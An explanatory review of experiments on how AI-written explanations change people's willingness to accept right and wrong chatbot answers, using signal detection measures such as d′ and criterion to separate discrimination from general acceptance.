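# How AI-written explanations affect people's ability to reject wrong answers

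## Accepting or rejecting an AI's answer, and how to measure it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily explain their answers in ordinary prose. A person who asks one whether a claim about a vaccine is true will usually get a verdict (the AI's own answer, or its judgement that the claim is true or false) and a paragraph arguing for it. The person then has to accept or reject the verdict. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have run many experiments on this decision, mostly to find out whether the explanation helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The results are easy to misread because several common ways of scoring these experiments do not distinguish people who judge answers better from people who accept answers more often.

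Deciding whether to accept an AI's answer is hardest when the person cannot check it. To study this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. Participants knew enough to read about the problems but mostly not enough to solve them. People who can solve a problem don't need the explanation and may ignore it, so testing them would reveal little about what explanations do. Laypeople who consult an AI about law or medicine are in the same position as the participants. This difficulty also bears on the case for keeping a human in charge of an AI's recommendations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe the hope that people will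 follow correct recommendations and override mistaken ones, but add that in practice people often follow mistaken ones or override correct ones.

In these experiments, an explanation is text that gives reasons why an answer is correct, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. Palod and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek R1, produce answers and a different model, DeepSeek V3, then write arguments for them. These post-hoc explanations could not have been a record of how R1 worked, yet participants rated 83.0% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had arrived at its answer. They rated only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning traces, the intermediate text it produces before its final answer, helpful in this way. Traces may not show how a model reached its answer either, since earlier studies that Palod and colleagues cite found some that did not faithfully reflect what the model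 had computed. Readers who use an explanation to infer how the AI worked may therefore be mistaken, though the reasons it gives may still be good or bad reasons for the answer.

### The four outcomes

The AI's answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
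| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A measure of one means little without the other, because people can avoid overreliance by rejecting every answer and underreliance by accepting every answer. An intervention that made participants suspicious of all answers would look successful in an experiment that measured only overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found that 13 reported overreliance while only 8 reported underreliance.

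A person can correctly reject an AI's wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a patient may rightly disbelieve a chatbot's diagnosis and still have no idea what is wrong. Error recovery is the harder task of rejecting a wrong AI answer and giving the correct one instead. When a question has only two possible answers, such as true and false, rejecting the wrong one identifies the right one. Most experiments in this literature use two-option tasks, so they do not distinguish error recovery from rejection alone.

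### Discrimination and criterion

Two acceptance rates summarise the table. H is the share of right answers that people accept, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. An ideal judge would have H = 1 and F = 0. Changes in these rates are hard to interpret because, if both rise, people may have become more trusting without getting better at spotting errors.

Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, separates how well a reader tells right answers from wrong ones from how readily they accept answers in general. It assumes that the reader finds each answer more or less plausible and accepts any answer above some threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap considerably, since some wrong answers sound convincing and some right ones sound odd. The theory represents the groups as bell curves of equal width along a scale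 of plausibility. The reader's performance then depends on the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold.

The calculation uses a function z, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Discrimination is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, and its measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a study of people working with automatic classifiers, defines d′ as the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures a person's general readiness to accept answers, whether they are right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis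 and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI recommendations. In that paper, a negative c means the person leans toward accepting, a positive c means they lean toward rejecting, and zero means they lean neither way.

The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, and participants often judge so few answers that their rates reach these values. For example, a person who accepts all four wrong answers in a session has F = 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. With so few answers, the correction noticeably changes the result, so d′ values for single participants are rough.

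A person's d′ also depends on the questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that used deliberately hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants who saw an answer without explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.33. The paper attributes this to the choice of questions and does not present it as a general finding about people. It is therefore safest to compare d′ between conditions that use the same questions.

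### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the measures behave. An AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Without explanations, people accept 75% of its right answers (H = 0.75) and 50% of its wrong ones (F = 0.50). With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers (H = 0.90) and 73% of the wrong ones (F = 0.73). The table also shows what happens if people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that gets only 500 right.

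| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 right, no explanations | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| 800 right, explanations | 720 | 80 | 146 | 54 | 774 |
| 500 right, no explanations | 375 | 125 | 250 | 250 | 625 |
| 500 right, explanations | 450 | 50 | 365 | 135 | 585 |

With the better AI, people make 74 more correct decisions per thousand when they see explanations. This is because they accept more of the AI's answers, most of which are right. Their criterion shifts from −0.34 to −0.95, but d′ is 0.67 with and without explanations, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also accept more wrong answers, 146 per thousand decisions instead of 100, and the number they catch falls by nearly half.

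With the worse AI, the same change in behaviour leads to 40 fewer correct decisions. Whether explanations raise or lower accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the share of correct decisions is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). Explanations add 0.15 to H and 0.23 to F, so they raise accuracy only if 0.15p is greater than 0.23(1 − p), which requires the AI to be right more than about 61% of the time. The criterion shifts by the same amount for both, but H rises less than F because it was already close to its ceiling, where the bell curve is low.

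A person who accepted every one of the better AI's answers without reading them would make 800 correct decisions out of 1,000, more than the careful readers in either condition. For a reader who knows p and minds both kinds of mistake equally, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. For p = 0.8 and d′ = 0.67 this is about −2.1, which means accepting 99% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones. The result is roughly 802 correct decisions, so at this level of discrimination, human review of an AI that is right four times in five can add only about two correct decisions in a thousand. Review would be worth much only if d′ were larger or if accepting an error did far more harm than rejecting a right answer. In the second case, the number of correct decisions is the wrong measure.

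### Why trust ratings and average accuracy mislead

Asking people whether they trust an AI is the simplest way to measure trust, and many experimenters do this, but it doesn't measure reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the usual distinction, defining trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party and reliance as whether people act on the advice. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own trust and intention to rely on an AI correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Raees and Papangelis give some reasons for the gap. One person may rate a system highly because it tends to share their opinions, and another may distrust a system but have to use it.

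A trust rating is usually a single judgement about the system, so it can't show whether a person treats the system's right answers differently from its wrong ones. Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with how often people accept answers, they could at best stand in for the criterion (the overall tendency to accept) and would carry no information about d′ (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones).

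Average accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, has the advantage of measuring behaviour. It is also the most common measure, reported by 16 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Its weakness, as the invented example shows, is that the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and reports a real case from an experiment on used-car prices. The AI was right 75% of the time, and correct decisions rose from 61.8% under the plainest display to 66.9% under the richest, mainly because people agreed with the AI more often.

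Studies use the term "appropriate reliance" differently. Schemmer and others define it as the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act accordingly, but Mishra and colleagues score it as the correctness of the final decision. Under their scoring, appropriate reliance improved in the car experiment even though, by their own analysis, discrimination did not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes formally dividing the accuracy people lose into a part due to following the AI too often or too seldom and a part due to failing to tell when to follow it. The losses in the invented example can be divided in a similar way. With explanations and the better AI, people make 28 fewer correct decisions than the 802 their discrimination would allow. Getting the remaining 198 right would require better discrimination.

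### Other measures in use

Many experimenters have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this design. It lets researchers see who changed their mind, which a group of related measures depends on.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of final decisions that match the AI's answer | Whether the AI was right |
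| Switch fraction | Where person and AI first disagreed, share of cases in which the person adopted the AI's answer | Whether the AI was right |
| Weight of advice | For numerical estimates, how far the person moved towards the AI's figure (0 = not at all, 1 = all the way) | Whether the move was an improvement |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the person was first wrong and the AI right, share of cases in which the person switched | Cases in which both first agreed |
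| Relative self-reliance | Where the person was first right and the AI wrong, share of cases in which the person held firm | Cases in which both first agreed |
| False trust | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Right answers that the person rejected |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), an overview of the field, treats switch fraction and weight of advice as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and considers appropriate reliance harder to measure. The measures that come closest to capturing it are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They objected to simpler counts because a person who accepts a right answer may have known it already, in which case the AI's advice had no influence. H and F for all answers include such cases, so they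 describe how good the person is as a final filter, with their own knowledge mixed in, while the two relative measures isolate the response to advice that contradicts a first opinion.

For a question with two options, the relative measures are the same as H and 1 − F, calculated only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, so they can also yield d′ and c. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting fake hotel reviews. They estimated that when people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicates that people mostly kept their first answer. The same people could easily show a negative c over all answers, because they will rarely abandon an AI answer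 that they had already reached themselves. Whether people appear to rely too much or too little on AI can therefore depend on which answers the experimenter counts.

The relative measures leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, so they miss mistakes the two share. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses these measures, justifies the restriction on the ground that agreement gives no clear sign of reliance. That is a fair reason as far as measurement goes, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people look less critically at an AI's reasoning when they already agree with its conclusion. If an explanation confirmed people in an error they already held, neither relative measure would capture it. The restriction also excludes a common use of chatbots, in which the person starts with no answer of their own.

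False trust, the measure that Palod and colleagues propose, requires no first answer. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and so the risk a person runs by acting on an answer they have accepted. It is a weaker measure of judgement because, as Palod and colleagues note, somebody who judged every answer wrong would have the lowest false trust. It also changes with the AI's error rate even if people behave identically. In the invented example without explanations, false trust is 14% when the AI gets 800 answers right (100 of 700 accepted) and 40% when it gets 500 right (250 of 625). And since the denominator includes the right answers that people accept, false trust can fall while people accept more of the wrong answers. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, false trust was 47.3% among participants who saw only the answer and 43.9% among those who also saw an argument in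 its favour, yet the second group accepted more of the wrong answers (58.0% against 54.2%).

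## What an added explanation does to acceptance

People often accept an AI's answer even when it comes with little or no argument. If participants accept 80% of an AI's wrong answers that come with explanations, the explanations may have caused all, some or none of that acceptance. The only way to find out is to show other participants the same answers without the explanations. Several recent experiments measure how far people follow a short answer, and a few compare short answers with answers that include an argument.

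### How far people follow the answer itself

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven short puzzles, each of which invites a quick wrong answer. In a familiar puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants typed their answers and could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

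In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a much stronger tendency to accept both. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

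The 79.8% describes people who wanted help, because participants chose when to consult the chatbot and those who were sure of an answer had less reason to ask. The chatbot also gave a short rationale with each answer, and no group saw the answers without one, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the answer and the explanation.

The puzzles had no list of options, so the experiments also separate rejecting a wrong answer from finding the right one. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. So most people who rejected the chatbot's answer could solve the puzzle. Those who followed it may have had no good reason to doubt it, or no better answer.

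In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). By these figures, d′ was about 1.22 with payment and feedback and about 0.31 without, while c differed less (−0.81 against −1.00). Payment and feedback therefore helped people judge the answers, rather than simply making them suspicious, but we can't tell which mattered more because the experiment combined them. These participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave set a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. This lowered accuracy, but they found no reliable evidence that it changed how selectively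 people followed the advice.

A person who doesn't know the answer can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people do this when an AI is available. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They expected that online text would rarely mention such details, so a language model would invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost every question wrongly. Participants who followed it were therefore not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, as participants in most studies of reliance might have been.

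In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with wrong answers recorded in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI therefore didn't only fill gaps in people's knowledge, but also led them to answer questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, access to the AI raised these participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

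Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost if they declined, so they had a good reason to say "I don't know". In the second experiment, those with access to the AI declined only 2% of the time and were right on 17% of the questions. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for participants without the AI. People with the AI would have done better to decline every question. In the two later experiments, reminders of the payment rule beside each question raised the rate of declining to 7% or 8%, still far below the rate without the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared without participants asking for it, and the effect was just as large.

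These results show how readily people accept wrong answers, but they don't measure discrimination, because the AI gave almost no right answers and H therefore cannot be compared with F. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right, in which case giving fewer such answers would often be reasonable. The experiment does show that acceptance can be high without long explanations, since the researchers had instructed the model to answer briefly.

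### From a bare answer to an argument

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the classic comparison of answers with and without explanations, predates chatbots. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with recommendations from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw reasons, such as highlighted words in the review. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The study influenced later research because designers had hoped that bad explanations would help people notice bad answers.

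An AI that argues in conversation can answer the reader's objections, unlike highlighted words. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared conversations of up to five minutes with bare hints that only named an option as correct. The conversations were substantially more persuasive but gave participants little help in telling truth from falsehood. Assistants arguing for true answers had an advantage over those arguing for false ones only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. With bare hints, true answers had no such advantage.

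In the first of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the last discussion, the model always argued against the participant's first answer. Participants switched to its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. For that discussion, the researchers had picked the question each participant was least sure of, from either their correct or their incorrect answers, so one should expect lower switching rates in general.

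Jones and colleagues also found that people learned which assistants to trust only if they received the correct answer after each discussion. With that feedback, an assistant that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Together with Shaw and Nave's result on payment and feedback, this suggests that people need outside information about when the AI has been wrong, which more argument from the AI doesn't supply. People who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer will seldom get such information quickly, if at all.

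### Explanations and sources, separately and together

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* isolates the effect of a written explanation more cleanly than *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, which used an AI that could not write prose, or the study by Jones and colleagues, which changed several things at once by replacing a hint with a conversation. Before the main experiment, its researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in 9. The researchers then had participants make follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

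In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. With each question they saw one reply from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers independently varied whether the reply's answer was right, whether an explanation followed it and whether three clickable sources appeared below. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. The researchers did not reveal this, and participants never learned whether their own answers were correct.

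The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, using the same wording for right and wrong answers and limiting each explanation to one paragraph of at most 180 words. They edited the replies lightly for readability and, for the condition without explanations, kept only the opening sentence with the answer. Although they had prompted ChatGPT to defend the wrong answers, they judged these explanations similar to what it produces when simply asked the question. The sources came from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. They were real pages that tended to contain accurate information, so a reader who followed the links beside a wrong answer had a fair chance of discovering the error.

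The first two columns of the table below show how often participants agreed with Theta. The other columns are calculated from those rates, the last on the assumption that people would behave the same way if the AI were right nine times in ten.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions, AI right 50% | Correct decisions, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
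| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The criterion fell from −0.61 to −0.86 without sources and from −0.55 to −0.79 with them. Without sources, agreement rose by 11.0 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, so d′ also rose, though it stayed below zero. With sources, explanations slightly lowered d′. Each d′ in the table has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so neither change in d′ can be distinguished from chance. The paper reports no significant difference between the effects of explanations on agreement with right answers and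 with wrong ones.

The paper reports that explanations raised accuracy when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong, but this would also happen if explanations only made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong.

Sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, a statistically significant difference in effect. Only the two conditions with sources have a positive d′, but neither value is clearly above zero, so sources probably brought people from worse than guessing to about the level of guessing. Which display leads to the most correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Sources without an explanation did best in the experiment, where Theta was right half the time. By the rates in the table, sources with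 an explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, because people would accept more right answers, though they would still accept 76.9% of the wrong ones.

Participants' own ratings help explain why explanations did so little for their judgement. Without sources, they rated how well replies with explanations justified their answers at an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. With an explanation, confidence in the final answer rose from 4.55 to 5.26 for right answers and from 4.92 to 5.47 for wrong ones. The share of participants who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when it was right and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. Explanations therefore satisfied readers about equally in both cases, and made them less inclined to ask a question that might have exposed an error. Some participants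 also treated the mere presence of reasons as evidence. Twenty-eight wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one remarked that the missing reasons made an answer "too hard to trust".

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases in which links were available. When they clicked, they agreed with 81.7% of the right answers and 63.0% of the wrong ones (d′ of about 0.57). When they did not, they agreed with 74.8% of the right answers and 75.8% of the wrong ones (d′ of about −0.03). People decided for themselves whether to click, so those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers after opening a page that probably contradicted them. People clicked slightly less often when an explanation was present, so explanations may also have discouraged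 checking, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, compared with an average of 73.2% for wrong answers without an explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of adding an explanation. This finding rests on three questions, which may also have differed from the others in other ways. And because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, the experiment can't show whether contradictions help people spot errors or make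 them doubt whatever they are reading.

### What the choice of questions does to these results

Theta's questions were deliberately hard, and most people leaned toward the wrong answer before seeing its reply. This makes d′ negative for answers alone and affects how to interpret the apparent improvement from adding explanations.

If a fluent explanation leads people to give less weight to their own opinion, their acceptance will depend less on whether the answer matches what they already thought, and d′ will move toward zero. On misleading questions d′ starts below zero, so people would seem to get better at telling right from wrong only because they rely less on their own mistaken opinions. On questions where people's opinions are mostly sound, the same change would lower a positive d′. The rise from −0.33 to −0.17 fits this account, but it also fits a more hopeful one, in which explanations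 for right answers contain true facts that correct a misconception. Separating the two would require the same experiment on questions that people usually answer correctly.

Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues also chose questions that people find hard. Without an AI, or before hearing from one, their participants answered 45.8%, 27.5% and 49% of the questions correctly, respectively. The high rates of following wrong answers in these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often people do this in everyday use. People who know something about the subject should reject more wrong answers, and the chatbots most people use are right far more often than half the time.

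### Averages over many experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) statistically combined the results of many experiments. On average, people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation performed better than people working alone, but the analysis found no improvement over people who had only the prediction.

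*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect estimates from 106 experiments and found that AI explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

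The second pattern is to be expected if people can't easily tell a good AI's errors from its correct answers, because they then override it about as readily when it is right as when it is wrong. But the averages measure performance, so they could hide a rise in acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Most of the experiments also used older systems that classified images, records or short texts and explained their answers by highlighting features or showing similar past cases. Few tested the persuasive paragraphs that language models now write.

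## Fact-checking with the help of wrong explanations

Fact-checking is a clear way to study how people decide whether to accept an AI's answer, because an outside source has already settled whether each claim is true. The AI gives its verdict along with a paragraph arguing for it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare explanations by GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, with an older kind of help, passages from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate than the chatbots of 2026, and the numbers below describe how people responded to that model.

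### Explanations against passages

Si and colleagues drew 200 claims, half true and half false, from FoolMeTwice, a collection that crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool other readers. They used only claims that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. For each claim, a search program picked the ten most relevant paragraphs, averaging 188 words each. GPT-3.5 received the claim with these paragraphs, judged whether it was true, and explained why in a short paragraph. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Without the paragraphs it was right for 59.5%, about as often as people who saw only the claim.

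Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, each judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw the ten passages, GPT-3.5's explanation, the passages and explanation together, or GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides. The instructions discouraged web searches, and participants had no time limit. This design gives 1,600 judgements (20 × 16 × 5), though the paper reports 1,500.

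The table leaves out the group that saw arguments for both sides. The overall figure for passages and explanation together is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What participants saw | Correct, all claims | Correct where GPT-3.5 was right | Correct where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
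| Claim, passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, explanations and passages helped about equally, but people with explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim and people with passages took 2.53. This is an advantage for someone with many claims to check. The people with passages can't have read everything in that time, since ten paragraphs come to about 1,900 words. They were probably searching the text more than reading it, because the display highlighted the claim's keywords and showed only the first paragraph in full unless they opened the others.

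Copying GPT-3.5's verdict every time would have been even faster. It would also have been right for 78% of the claims, slightly more than the readers of its explanations got right, so their own judgement added nothing on average, as in the invented example.

### When GPT-3.5 was wrong

People who saw explanations were the most accurate group when GPT-3.5 was right and the least accurate when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were correct 35% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin and worse than the 49% accuracy of people who had no help. Some of the low score would have occurred anyway, because the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong were also harder for people. Unaided accuracy fell from 61% on the claims it got right to 49% on the claims it got wrong. Comparing the two groups on the same claims accounts for this difference in difficulty.

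These scores mean that readers of the explanations accepted 87% of GPT-3.5's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.74 and a c of −0.76. The unaided group never saw the verdicts, but their judgements agreed with 61% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, a d′ of 0.25. If the explanations had only made people more willing to agree, raising agreement with right verdicts to 87% would have raised agreement with wrong ones to about 81%. Agreement with wrong ones was only 65%, so the explanations seem to have helped readers tell right verdicts from wrong ones, while also making them much more willing to accept verdicts in general. Readers of the passages had a d′ of 0.91 and a c of −0.35, so they discriminated about as well or a little better, and leaned far less toward GPT-3.5's conclusions. With groups this small, each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.4, so none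 of the three aids clearly improved discrimination more than the others.

At the rates in the table, people make more correct decisions with explanations than with passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, just above this threshold. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct about 82% of the time with explanations and about 77% with passages. With explanations, they would still accept about two in three of the AI's errors.

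Showing the passages beside the explanation did not solve the problem. Where GPT-3.5 was wrong, people shown both were correct 43% of the time, compared with 35% for those shown only the explanation and 54% for those shown only the passages. Si and colleagues found no significant gain over the explanation alone. People shown both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they did spend time on the passages, and the explanation no longer saved time. They were still the most accurate of the four groups by the calculated overall figure, because they kept the explanation's benefit where GPT-3.5 was right. Si and colleagues judge the combination redundant, which is fair for time but a little harsh for accuracy.

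GPT-3.5 had worked from the same passages, but gaps in them explain only a minority of the cases in which they were no use for catching its errors. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 44 of the 200 claims, and for 32 of those the passages contained everything a reader needed to correct it. The search had found every sentence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 80.4% of those and for 67.6% of the rest.

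### Why people believed or caught the errors

Participants wrote down how they had reached each judgement. Those who followed a wrong explanation most often said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. The quotations persuaded people even when the quotations or the reasoning based on them were wrong. People also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so a wrong explanation generally did not make them stop and think.

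People who had only the explanation most often caught errors because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim, in flowery wording, was that the American jurist Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. One participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim". People who also had the passages caught errors mostly by reading them (63.5% of cases) and less often by noticing contradictions in the explanation (15.9%).

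People also rejected right explanations for bad reasons. When they saw only the explanation, 46.4% of these mistakes came from personal knowledge or a guess. One person believed a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they remembered a tour there. When people also saw the passages, they could check GPT-3.5 against evidence, but they made new kinds of mistakes. They mostly misread the evidence (38.1%) or found too little of it and guessed (28.6%).

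Participants also rated their confidence, which Si and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. With any kind of help, their confidence averaged above 0.6 even when they were wrong. People who read explanations were somewhat less confident than those who read passages, whether they were right or wrong. A single paragraph from GPT-3.5 therefore did not make people unusually confident, though they were confident enough to act on it.

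### How much weight the numbers bear

Each person saw only four or five claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so the spread between people is wide. The standard deviations are 22 percentage points for the 35%, 24 for the 49% and 26 for the 54%. With so few claims each, chance alone would produce a spread of about this size even if everyone were equally good at catching errors, so the figures don't show whether some people were better at it than others.

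The averages are more reliable than the individual scores, but not very precise. Based on the printed means and spreads, the 19-point gap between explanations and passages is a little over two standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. The 14-point gap between explanations and no help at all is about 1.7 standard errors. Si and colleagues call it significant, but it would pass the usual 5% threshold only in a test that looks for a difference in one direction. It is safer to conclude that wrong explanations left people worse off than passages would have, and probably worse off than no help at all.

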